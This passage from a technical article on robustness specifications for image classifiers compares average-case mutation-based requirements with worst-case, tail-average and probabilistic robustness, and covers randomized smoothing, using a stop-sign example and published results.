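| Li, Chen and colleagues | Aircraft safety | 5 | 300 | 47 to 386 seconds | 0.015 to 0.076 |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | Rocket landing | 9 | 100 | 13 to 34 seconds | 0.079 to 0.652 |

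The rows are not a fair comparison, since the two papers use different input distributions, different hardware and mostly different networks. Li, Chen and colleagues report that branch and bound timed out after two hours on every aircraft network, but they compared their method with a basic version that always splits the longest side of a box. Boetius and colleagues got their best results with a different splitting rule.

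The number of inputs limits both methods more than the number of neurons does. With nine inputs, one gap was 0.652, so large that we can learn little about the classifier from it. Boetius and colleagues solved the census problem in under 30 minutes with up to seven inputs, but did not solve it within an hour with eight. Networks with up to 10,000 neurons took about as long as small ones, though the researchers caution that the larger networks may not have learned anything more complicated.

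A road-sign photo has thousands of pixels, but a mutation with an angle, a brightness and a blur strength has only three settings. A developer could therefore treat the mutation as the first layer of the network and split only the ranges of those three settings. The proof tool would still have to find useful limits for both the image operations and a large classifier, which is much harder than finding them for a network of 300 neurons.

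### Reporting a sampled or proved pass

After a sampled pass at 95% confidence, the developer can say that a classifier below the floor would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. This doesn't mean the classifier has a 95% probability of meeting the floor, as people often assume, because that probability also depends on how likely the classifier was to meet it before the test. If a team tests 100 versions that are all slightly below the floor, about five could pass, and none of those would meet the floor.

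Once a pass is proved, the developer can say that the average is at or above the floor for the stated inputs and distribution, with no allowance for sampling error. The proof applies to the mathematical description of the network, but computers round their arithmetic, and Boetius and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't yet account for rounding errors in the probability calculations. If the proof clears the floor by only a very small margin, the developer therefore needs to check the rounding separately.

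The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks covers both kinds of evidence. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, gives an overview of the methods. Part 2, from 2023, is the standard on formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in 2025. Its requirement to fix the perturbations and the threshold before the assessment should also cover the sample size, the confidence level and the planned looks at the data, because changing any of these after seeing the results can turn a failure into a pass.

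## What a pass guarantees and what it does not

A pass shows that the classifier's average predicted probability over the mutation set is within the bound. This limits how many of the mutated photos can fail, but any particular photo usually still can, and the result doesn't cover changes that the specification doesn't list.

### How many mutations can fail

The earlier limit on missed stop signs, $\varepsilon/(1 - \tau)$, has a general form. Call $1 - p(y \mid m(x))$ the shortfall of a mutation. After a pass, the weighted average shortfall is at most $\varepsilon$, and no shortfall is negative. If the correct label's probability is below $\theta$ on mutations with a total weight of $W$, each of these has a shortfall of more than $1 - \theta$, so

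$$W \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \theta}$$

This is Markov's inequality. In the stop-sign example, the measured average is 0.943, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.057. With $\theta$ = 0.5, $W$ is at most 0.114. Each of the 20 mutations has a weight of 0.05, so the probability of "stop" can be below one half for at most two of them, and it is for only one.

Someone who knows only that the classifier passed a floor of 0.90 has to use $\varepsilon$ = 0.10, which allows more failures.

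| Probability of "stop" below | Most mutations out of 20, if the average is 0.943 | Most mutations out of 20, if the average is at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 19 |

When a classifier passes a check based on a sample, the developer should use the $\varepsilon$ that the sample supports at the chosen confidence level, which is larger than the one computed from the sample mean.

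The inequality also gives a minimum accuracy. A classifier that returns its most probable label can mislabel a photo only if the correct label has a probability of at most one half. The weighted share of errors is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$, so a floor of 0.90 guarantees an accuracy of at least 80% over the mutation set. The dataset-wide version of the requirement allows all the errors to fall on the same photos, so the correct label's average probability could be one half or less for up to a fifth of the photos.

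### The worst single mutation

One mutation can account for the entire shortfall. With $n$ equally weighted mutations, the shortfalls add up to at most $n\varepsilon$, so every mutation satisfies

$$p(y \mid m_i(x)) \ge 1 - n\varepsilon$$

In the example this gives 1 − 20 × 0.057 = −0.14, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative. To rule out any probability under 0.5 among 20 mutations, the developer needs $\varepsilon$ to be at most 0.025, so the floor must be at least 0.975. A floor above 0.975 also rules out a tie at exactly 0.5. With 1,000 mutations, the floor must be at least 0.9995 to rule out any probability under 0.5.

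If the weights differ, the limit for mutation $i$ is $1 - \varepsilon/q_i$, which is informative only if the mutation's weight exceeds $\varepsilon$. A floor of 0.90 therefore guarantees nothing about any one mutation with a weight of 10% or less. In a continuous range such as rotation, each exact angle has zero weight, so the floor guarantees nothing about any particular angle.

### Repeated attempts

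The running example has one failing mutation in 20. The chance of drawing it at least once in $k$ independent random draws is $1 - 0.95^k$, which is 0.05 for one draw, 0.51 for 14 and 0.64 for 20. Someone who can choose the mutation needs only one attempt if they know which one fails, and at most 20 if they have to try each in turn. If we know only that the average is 0.943, two mutations could be failing, and the chance of drawing at least one of them in 20 random draws would be 0.88.

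Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, give a similar calculation for a model whose outputs are random. If ten inputs each have an independent 0.85 probability of a safe output, the probability that all ten outputs are safe is only 0.197. They use this example to explain why they set their requirement on the whole set of inputs instead of on each input.

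A system in long use needs a very small $\varepsilon$ for the same reason. To keep the chance of any error in 1,000 independent encounters below 1%, the error rate must be at most about one in 100,000. The error rate can be as high as $2\varepsilon$, so a bound on the average guarantees this only if $\varepsilon$ is at most about 0.000005.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but in practice failures often cluster. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. They made about 24 altered versions of each image by shifting, cropping, rescaling or rotating it, or by placing text on it. For the two-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-2B, the answer changed on 7.9% of the altered versions, and 37.6% of the images had at least one changed answer, compared with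 about 86% if the changes had been independent. Wrong answers became right almost as often as right answers became wrong, so not every change was a new error.

### From listed changes to unlisted ones

Older experiments give good reason to doubt that a classifier tested on fog, blur and rotation will also cope with glare. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained one network design from scratch on photos of 16 kinds of object, using a different distortion each time. The networks beat human observers on the distortion they had trained on. To people, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise.

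Training a network on many distortions at once did not make it robust to a new one. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight, but only 11 to 14% on the noise left out of their training. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

Later training methods did better on unfamiliar changes, though less well than their benchmark scores suggested. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least similar to those in the ImageNet-C benchmark. They adjusted the strengths so that a network with standard training made about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. Seven methods that alter training images to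 improve robustness all had higher error on the new set than on ImageNet-C, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions | Gain over standard training, ImageNet-C | Gain over standard training, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
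| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost most of its advantage, while AugMix, which combines many simple changes, kept more than half. Mintun and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the training changes resemble the test corruptions. In one experiment, training on shifted and rotated images improved accuracy on motion blur, although no training image contained motion blur. The method overlaid several altered copies of a photo, and overlaid shifted copies look blurred. Training on colour changes did not help. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the distance to the most similar training change predicted the error well.

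Mintun and colleagues also tested five models whose robustness did not come mainly from altered training images, and found no consistent loss on the new corruptions. A pass is therefore better evidence about unlisted changes if the listed mutations were absent from training. They recommend holding back some kinds of corruption for the final test, as with any other data.

### Do larger models transfer better?

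The networks in those experiments were small by current standards, and recent results for larger ones are mixed. On the six artificial distortions of *LAION-C*, the larger models in a family usually did better. One vision transformer scored 36.4% in its base size and 57.3% in its "huge" size, though the two were only about 3 points apart on ordinary photos. The huge version also divides images into finer patches, so size may not explain the whole gain. The best model reached 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best human observer.

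Even so, transfer was far from complete. One distortion redraws the photo as short vertical strokes of colour. The huge model labelled 51% of these images correctly, and more than 93% after training on the exact distortions. The images therefore contained information that the model had not learned to use before that training.

Three studies from 2026 found that larger models were not consistently more robust to everyday changes. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models on 133 image changes of various kinds and strengths, and measured the share that reduced accuracy by more than a tenth of its original level. On a benchmark of questions that depend heavily on the image, this share was 3.8% for the Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, and 5.3% for the one with 8 billion. For three sizes of InternVL3.5, it was between 8.3% and 9.8%,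 also with no steady trend.

Wani and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more stable. Accuracy on the original images was 47% for the Gemma-3 model with 4 billion parameters and 53% for the one with 12 billion, but the share of images with at least one changed answer also rose, from 47% to 67%.

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far compressing, brightening or blurring an image moved its embedding, the list of numbers that a vision model computes from the image and passes on to other programs. In OpenAI's CLIP family, the larger models' embeddings generally moved more, while in Meta's DINO v2 family the larger model's moved less. Movement isn't a direct measure of errors, but they found that accuracy fell roughly in line with it.

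These results are compatible with those on *LAION-C*, because a larger model can be right more often on distorted photos, through better object recognition in general, and still change its answer as often as a smaller one. None of the three 2026 studies tested a model above 32 billion parameters, so their findings may not hold for the largest current systems. For now, testing a model under a given condition is a better guide to its robustness there than its size.

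A developer who tests only the strongest version of a mutation can miss a failure at a milder setting. Saxena and colleagues found that mild glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, did more damage than strong glass blur. The models lost 8.1 points on average under mild glass blur, but only 1.6 under severe darkening.

### Equal scores, different classifiers

AugMix and Patch Gaussian had almost the same error on ImageNet-C, 49.2% and 49.3%, but differed by more than 4 points on the new corruptions. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) call the general problem underspecification. The training data don't determine a unique solution, so two networks can perform equally well on them but compute their answers in different ways, and may then behave differently on other data. The researchers conclude that testing alone can't provide enough assurance for widely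 deployed, general-purpose AI systems.

The same argument applies to a mutation set. Suppose one classifier recognises stop signs by the letters and another by the red colour. If none of the 20 mutations affects the colour, both could score 0.943. The first would still recognise an old sign that has faded to pink, but the second might not. Adding a mutation that removes the colour would distinguish these two classifiers, but others could still differ in ways that the longer list doesn't cover.

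Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also give a reason why training might favour the cruder rule. In Bayesian inference, the odds between two solutions depend on how well each fits the data and on how complex it is. With $n$ training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of solution $u$ over solution $v$ is approximately

$$n(\ell_v - \ell_u) + (\lambda_v - \lambda_u)\ln n$$

Here $\ell$ is the average loss per example and $\lambda$ measures complexity. Suppose the colour rule $u$ has a loss 0.001 higher than the letter rule $v$, but a complexity 5 lower. With 10,000 examples, the two terms are −10 and 46, so the colour rule is favoured despite its worse fit. With 100,000 examples, they are −100 and 58, so the letter rule is favoured. Ordinary network training is not Bayesian inference, and it is still a hypothesis that training favours similar rules.

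### The classifier that always answers "stop"

A classifier that labels every photo "stop" passes any floor set for stop signs. Real classifiers can come close to this. Geirhos and colleagues found that ResNet-152, a widely used network, labeled almost every image "bottle" under strong uniform noise. A test using only noisy photos of bottles would show nearly perfect accuracy.

A specification can rule out a classifier that always answers "stop" by setting a maximum average probability of "stop" for other signs, or a minimum average probability for those signs' own labels. An overall accuracy requirement rules it out only if the test set is reasonably balanced. If 92% of the test photos show stop signs, this classifier has an accuracy of 92%, and its average over the whole dataset also meets a minimum of 0.90.

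A milder form of the problem is a model that mostly ignores the image. Saxena and colleagues checked for this by removing the images. On a benchmark of difficult academic questions with ten possible answers each, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with the images and 24.4% without them. Its average accuracy rose slightly when they altered the images, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the model was getting little from the images to begin with. Saxena and colleagues therefore also report each loss in accuracy as a share of what the model gains from seeing the image.

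A classifier is excessively invariant when its output stays the same even though the content that determines the label has changed. In 2019, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues showed that they could replace an image's content with that of another class without changing a network's output. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to handwritten digits that altered which digit people saw. Classifiers proven robust to changes of that size kept their original answers, which were now wrong. The proof guaranteed the same prediction for every change up to a fixed size, including some that altered the correct label.

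Label-preserving mutations can't detect this failure, so the developer also needs mutations that change the label. For instance, an editor could turn the "50" on a speed-limit sign into "80". For the edited photos, the specification would set a ceiling on the average predicted probability of "50" and a floor on that of "80". A classifier that recognises speed-limit signs by their red ring and always answers "50" could meet every floor on photos of 50 signs, but it would fail this test.

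### When the average is the right quantity

Because a classifier can fail completely on snow and still pass, the requirement is too weak to be useful for some purposes, but for others the average is close to what the user needs.

Suppose a mapping company photographs 10,000 stop signs a year, and an employee spends two minutes correcting each one that the classifier misses. If the classifier behaves on these signs as it does in the running example, it misses 5%, or 500, which take about 17 hours to correct. If the misses are independent, their number will be between about 457 and 543 in 95% of years. A worst-case requirement would reject this classifier because of the snow, even though the misses caused by snow take only those 17 hours a year to correct. If the company knew only that the predicted probability averaged 0.943 over 20 equally common mutations, it would have to plan for up to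 1,000 misses, which may still be acceptable.

The average works here because the weather doesn't depend on where the classifier fails, and the mutation weights match how often each condition occurs. The total cost is also proportional to the number of misses, and there are enough separate cases to keep the yearly total near its expected value. If the company took all its photos in one week, a snowstorm could make the classifier miss most of them. For a car approaching a junction, a single miss can be fatal, and thousands of correct answers elsewhere don't compensate for it. The developer would need a much smaller $\varepsilon$ and a separate floor for snow.

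The easiest condition to overlook is that the changes don't depend on the classifier's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues distinguish common changes that occur without anyone trying to cause an error, such as compression and brightness adjustment, from changes designed to mislead a model. The same kind of change can belong to either group. Wani and colleagues placed boxes on images and varied only their contents. Empty boxes changed 4.3% of the answers and random characters changed 6.4%, but text naming an answer other than the model's own changed 19.2%. A bound on the average over captions that occur by chance therefore gives little protection against someone who chooses the words to cause a wrong answer.

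## Comparison with worst-case adversarial robustness

If someone picks the change to an input in order to cause an error, the average over all the changes is a poor guide to what will happen. The usual requirement for that situation is worst-case robustness, which replaces the average with the minimum. Over the same mutation set $M$ and with the same floor, it is

$$\min_{m \in M} p(y \mid m(x)) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

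With a floor of 0.90, the stop-sign classifier passes on its average of 0.943 and fails on its minimum of 0.05.

If a classifier's minimum predicted probability over the mutations meets a lower bound, its average does too, whatever the mutation weights, because an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. The reverse holds only when the lower bound on the average is very close to one.

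Most published work states the worst-case requirement in terms of labels instead of probabilities, so the correct label must be the most probable one after every change in $M$. In that form, neither requirement implies the other. A classifier that gives "stop" a probability of 0.55 on all 20 photos labels every one correctly, so it passes the worst-case test, but its average of 0.55 is far below the floor. A developer who wants high confidence and no mistakes has to specify both requirements.

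### Listed changes and norm balls

Comparisons of "average-case" with "adversarial" robustness often vary two things at once: how to combine the results, and which changes to include. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, give a definition that keeps these apart. A classifier fails on an input $x$ if there is an altered input $x^*$ that meets three conditions:

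1. It belongs to a set of admissible inputs.
2. It is within a stated distance of $x$.
3. It changes the classifier's behaviour by at least a stated amount.

For a mutation list, the admissible inputs are the 20 mutated photos, so the distance condition is unnecessary. Most research on adversarial examples instead treats every possible image as admissible and uses only the distance condition to limit which images are allowed. The allowed images then form a norm ball, which contains every image within a fixed distance of the original. The two usual distances are the largest change to any pixel value, written $\ell_\infty$, and the square root of the sum of the squared changes, written $\ell_2$.

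| | Average over the changes | Minimum over the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Listed changes | Mutation-based specification | Correct label after every listed change |
| Every image in a norm ball | Average accuracy under random pixel noise | Adversarial robustness in the usual sense |

A norm ball is mathematically convenient but matches human judgement badly. Most people cannot see the change when 2 is added to every pixel value of a 224 × 224 colour photo, on a scale from 0 to 255. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this change has an $\ell_2$ size of 3.0, while changing a single pixel value from 0 to 1 has a size of only 1.0.

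### Random and worst-case rotations

Isolating the effect of the minimum requires an experiment that keeps the set of changes fixed. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size in each direction. They measured accuracy under random changes from this range and under the worst of 775 combinations on a regular grid (31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts).

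They compared several training methods. One used small adversarial pixel changes from an $\ell_\infty$ ball. Another randomly rotated and shifted each training image. A third drew ten random rotations and shifts for each image and trained on the one with the highest loss.

| Images | Training | Unchanged | Random change | Worst change on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
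| MNIST digits | Adversarial pixel changes | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial pixel changes | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | Random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
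| ImageNet | Worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

With standard training, the gap between the last two columns ranges from 32 to 68 percentage points. Improving the average also didn't always improve the minimum. On ImageNet, training on random rotations raised accuracy under random changes by 5 points but worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points.

In the rows for adversarial pixel changes, protecting a classifier against every small pixel change gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, it lowered worst-case accuracy under those transformations from 26% to 1.2%. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent. Worst-case robustness over a norm ball therefore cannot replace a mutation list, although people often describe it as the stricter requirement.

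Part of the drop in accuracy could have come from shifts that cut off the edge of the object. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border around each image, so that no part of the image was cut off, and trained new networks on the bordered images. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

An attacker who tried only ten random changes per image, rather than the whole grid, reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20.1%. If every image had the same 39% chance of being misclassified after a random change, fewer than 1% would have been classified correctly all ten times, so the failures were concentrated on some of the images. On ImageNet, 47.8% were classified correctly all ten times, compared with the 1% expected if every image had the same chance of failing.

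The estimated minimum also depends on the search method. Against small pixel changes, attackers usually follow the gradient of the loss, which shows how to alter each pixel to make an error more likely. For rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, gradient search left accuracy at 62.7%, while the grid search reduced it to 2.8%. The loss has many small peaks as the angle varies, and gradient search stops at the nearest one. A developer who relied on it would have greatly overestimated the minimum. A grid search is practical here because the change has only three parameters.

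### Measures between the average and the minimum

A tail average is taken over only the worst share of the mutations, so it lies between the full average and the minimum. In the stop-sign example, the developer can move between the two by changing that share.

| Share of mutations averaged | Number of photos | Average probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 0.943 |
| Worst 25% | 5 | 0.802 |
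| Worst 10% | 2 | 0.520 |
| Worst 5% | 1 | 0.050 |

This classifier would therefore fail a floor of 0.90 on the worst quarter, but a classifier that gave 0.92 on every photo would pass. Unlike the minimum, the tail average uses the weights, so a failure that affects one photo in a million barely changes it.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a different scale, which raises the loss to a power before averaging:

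$$\lVert \ell \rVert_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{m \sim M}\big[\ell(m(x), y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

With $q = 1$ this is the average loss, and as $q$ grows it approaches the largest loss. In the running example, the largest log loss is 3.00, and the value is 0.16 at $q = 1$, 0.67 at $q = 2$, 2.22 at $q = 10$ and 2.91 at $q = 100$.

Plain sampling estimates this quantity badly when $q$ is large, because a few rare, high losses make up most of the total. Rice and colleagues instead draw changes with a probability proportional to the loss raised to a power $t$. They increase $t$ from 0 to $q$, so the sampling starts with ordinary random changes and gradually favours those with a higher loss. They then estimate the quantity as the geometric mean of the sampled losses.

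Tests of networks on CIFAR-10 used pixel changes of up to 0.03 and, separately, a mixture of flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, rescaling and cropping.

| Training | Changes tested | $q = 1$ | $q = 10$ | $q = 100$ | $q = 1{,}000$ | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pixels | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Adversarial | Pixels | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| Standard | Rotations and others | 0.44 | 2.45 | 4.64 | 4.89 | 5.63 |
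| Random changes | Rotations and others | 0.19 | 0.88 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

On pixel changes, the standard network had the lower average loss, but the adversarially trained network's worst loss was lower by a factor of 13, so which network is better depends on the measure. For rotations and other spatial changes, the loss at $q = 1{,}000$ is close to the worst loss, but for pixel changes it is still far below. An image has thousands of pixel values that can be changed in combination, so even a search that favours high losses seldom finds what a deliberate attack finds.

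Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that $q$ is hard to choose because no value of it has a practical meaning. A tail average doesn't have this problem, since "the worst 5% of conditions" is easy to explain to whoever must approve the requirement.

### Robustness to most changes

Robey and colleagues propose ignoring failures on a share $\rho$ of random changes, however bad those failures are. For a general loss, they define the $\rho$-essential supremum as the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$. In the stop-sign example with log loss, it is 0.01 if $\rho$ is 0.05, because the snow photo falls within the tolerance. If $\rho$ is 0.04, the photo is slightly too common to ignore, so the value jumps to 3.00.

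A threshold with such jumps is hard to train on, so their algorithm minimises the tail average instead, which is never smaller than the $\rho$-essential supremum. The tail average of the loss over the worst share $\rho$ is

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big(\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - \alpha,\, 0)\big]\Big)$$

At the best value of $\alpha$, about a share $\rho$ of the losses lies above it. Each round of training has three steps:

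1. Draw several random changes for each training image and compute the losses.
2. Adjust $\alpha$ for each image until about a share $\rho$ of its losses exceeds it.
3. Update the network to reduce only the losses above $\alpha$.

Robey and colleagues tested this on three image datasets, with pixel changes of up to 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers). Besides accuracy, they measured the share of images that a network labels correctly under at least 99% of random changes.

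| Images | Training | Unchanged | Random changes | Under attack | Images right on 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.4% | 91.3% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 84.4% | 84.2% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Probabilistic | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |
| SVHN | Standard | 94.4% | 94.3% | 2.7% | 89.4% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 91.2% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 83.8% |
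| SVHN | Probabilistic | 95.0% | 94.8% | 3.1% | 91.7% |
| MNIST | Standard | 99.4% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 96.7% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.2% | 99.1% | 94.5% | 98.3% |
| MNIST | Probabilistic | 99.3% | 99.3% | 26.0% | 98.5% |

Probabilistic training kept almost all of the accuracy on unchanged images and did best on the last measure in all three collections. The paper reports a lead of more than six points over every other method on CIFAR-10, but by its figures the lead over the best adversarial method is 5.65 points. The CIFAR-10 network was right on 99% of random changes for 88.6% of images, but its accuracy under attack was 0.7%. A network can therefore perform almost perfectly under random pixel noise and still have almost no protection against someone who chooses the noise.

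Whether an adversarially trained network beats a standard one on probabilistic robustness depends on the tolerance. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial network in the table beats the standard one by 3 points when the network has to classify an image correctly under 99% of random changes. When 90% is enough, it trails by 3 points (83.2% to 86.4%), because its lower accuracy on ordinary images then matters more. A comparison at one tolerance can therefore be misleading. *PRBench* covers 13 adversarial and probabilistic training methods, and reports clean accuracy, training cost and generalisation alongside both kinds of robustness. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) measures probabilistic robustness the same way, and counts a tie between the correct label's score and a wrong one as an error.

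### When the original photo is wrong

In *It begins with a boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) found a loophole in Robey and colleagues' definition by looking at the shape of the region that a classifier assigns to each label. Suppose a thin spike of the wrong label's region reaches the original image. Nearly all random changes move the image outside the spike, where it gets the correct label, so the loss is zero even though the original image is misclassified.

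A mutation-based specification has the same loophole. A classifier that is right on all 20 mutated photos but wrong on the original would pass, because the average doesn't include the original. The developer can fix this by separately requiring a minimum predicted probability for the correct class on the original photo. Including the original in the average with a weight of 1/21 would not be enough, since the average could stay within the bound even if the classifier got the original wrong.

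Bungert and colleagues make a similar repair by counting an image as a failure if the classifier mislabels either the image itself or too many randomly changed versions of it. The total failure rate is then the ordinary error rate plus the share of images that are classified correctly but lie too close to the boundary between labels. They interpret this second part as a measure of the boundary's length, so training for robustness favours short, smooth boundaries.

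Their general formula also puts the different requirements on one scale. Let $t$ be the share of changes that cause an error for one image, and $\Psi(t)$ the penalty for it. In the stop-sign example, $t$ is 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.10, the penalties are:

| Requirement | Penalty $\Psi(t)$ | Value at $t = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $t$ | 0.05 |
| Probabilistic robustness | 1 if $t > 0.10$, otherwise 0 | 0 |
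| Tail average | $t/0.10$, up to 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst case | 1 if $t > 0$, otherwise 0 | 1 |

The tail average also has a mathematical advantage. Bungert and colleagues proved that a best classifier exists for penalties of a similar form. For the all-or-nothing penalty of probabilistic robustness, they could prove this only when the classifier can output values between the two labels.

### Errors that no classifier can avoid

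The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on a task, and it is above zero when the same input can have different correct labels. Zhang and Sun (2024) point out in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* that people disagree about the label of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. Requiring robustness raises the Bayes error, because the classifier must also give consistent predictions around each input.

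For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the correct label changes at 5. A classifier that switches at 5 makes no errors. If it must also give the same answer everywhere within 0.5 of an input, it fails on inputs between 4.5 and 5.5, and no classifier can pass on more than 90% of inputs. If up to 10% of the surrounding interval may get the other label, only inputs between 4.6 and 5.4 fail, and the limit rises to 92%. With a tolerance of 40%, the limit is 98%.

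Zhang and Sun prove the general versions of these results. The upper limit on accuracy is higher for probabilistic robustness than for worst-case robustness, and it rises with the tolerance. They also show that under the best possible classifier, each input that is robust to most changes is robust to all changes within a smaller distance. In the example, an input that passes with a tolerance of 0.1 is at least 0.4 from the switch, so it is robust to every change smaller than 0.4.

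These limits are a weaker argument against the minimum than they seem. The inputs between 4.5 and 5.5 fail because the correct label changes within 0.5 of them, so it is unreasonable to require one answer throughout that range. A mutation list that people have checked for label preservation doesn't contain such changes. The remaining error is on photos that are ambiguous before any mutation, and the developer can leave those out of the base inputs.

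*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) adds that worst-case robustness is itself uncertain for the user. Even if a developer knows that 60% of test images have no adversarial example nearby, nobody can tell in advance whether the next image will have one.

### Randomized smoothing

In one important case, an average over random changes does guarantee something about every small change. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with its own average over random noise. Let $G(x)$ be the expected predictive probability of the correct label when the mutation adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel:

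$$G(x) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 I)}\big[p(y \mid x + e)\big]$$

Let $\Phi(a)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $a$. For any other image $x'$,

$$G(x') \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(G(x)) - \frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\lVert x - x' \rVert$ is the $\ell_2$ distance between the two images. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, prove this for any function with values between zero and one, so it doesn't matter how large or complicated the network is.

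The proof works by finding the most harmful classifier whose average at $x$ is still $G(x)$. Each noisy image has a position $u$ along the line from $x$ to $x'$, with $u = 0$ at $x$ and $u = d$ at $x'$, where $d$ is the distance between the two images.

1. Noise around $x'$ has the same shape as noise around $x$, but its centre has moved by $d$. The further along the line a noisy image is, the more likely it is to come from $x'$ rather than $x$.
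2. The average at $x'$ is therefore lowest if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of one up to some point $c$ and zero beyond it. Any other classifier with the same average at $x$ would have to move some probability past $c$, and this would raise the average at $x'$.
3. Around $x$, the position $u$ is normal with mean zero, so the average is $\Phi(c/\sigma)$. Setting this equal to $G(x)$ gives $c = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(G(x))$.
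4. Around $x'$, the mean of $u$ is $d$, so the average is $\Phi((c - d)/\sigma)$. Inserting $c$ gives the right side of the inequality.

Suppose the average under noise with $\sigma$ = 0.25 is 0.943. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.943)$ is 1.58, $G$ stays above 0.5 for every image within a distance of 1.58 × 0.25 = 0.395, so "stop" remains the most probable label. $G$ is guaranteed to stay above 0.90 only within a distance of 0.075.

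Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the corresponding result for a classifier that returns the label it gives most often under noise. They also showed that nobody can guarantee a longer distance without knowing more about the classifier, because the harmful classifier in the proof could be the real one. On ImageNet, their smoothed classifiers were provably correct on 49% of photos for all changes up to a distance of 0.5, and on 12% for all changes up to 3.0. Accuracy on unchanged photos was 67% in the first case and 44% in the second, because protecting against larger changes requires more noise. Salman and colleagues raised the 49% to 56% by training on images altered to lower the averaged probability.

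The guarantee applies to $G$, not to the original classifier. A single altered image has no weight in an average over continuous noise, so the original classifier can give "stop" a probability of 0.05 on that image while $G$ stays above one half. To use the guarantee, the system in the car has to run the classifier on many noisy copies of each photo and average the results. This average is an estimate of $G$. If the mean over 1,000 noisy copies is 0.943, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit of 0.904 at 95% confidence, which reduces the guaranteed distance from 0.395 to about 0.327.

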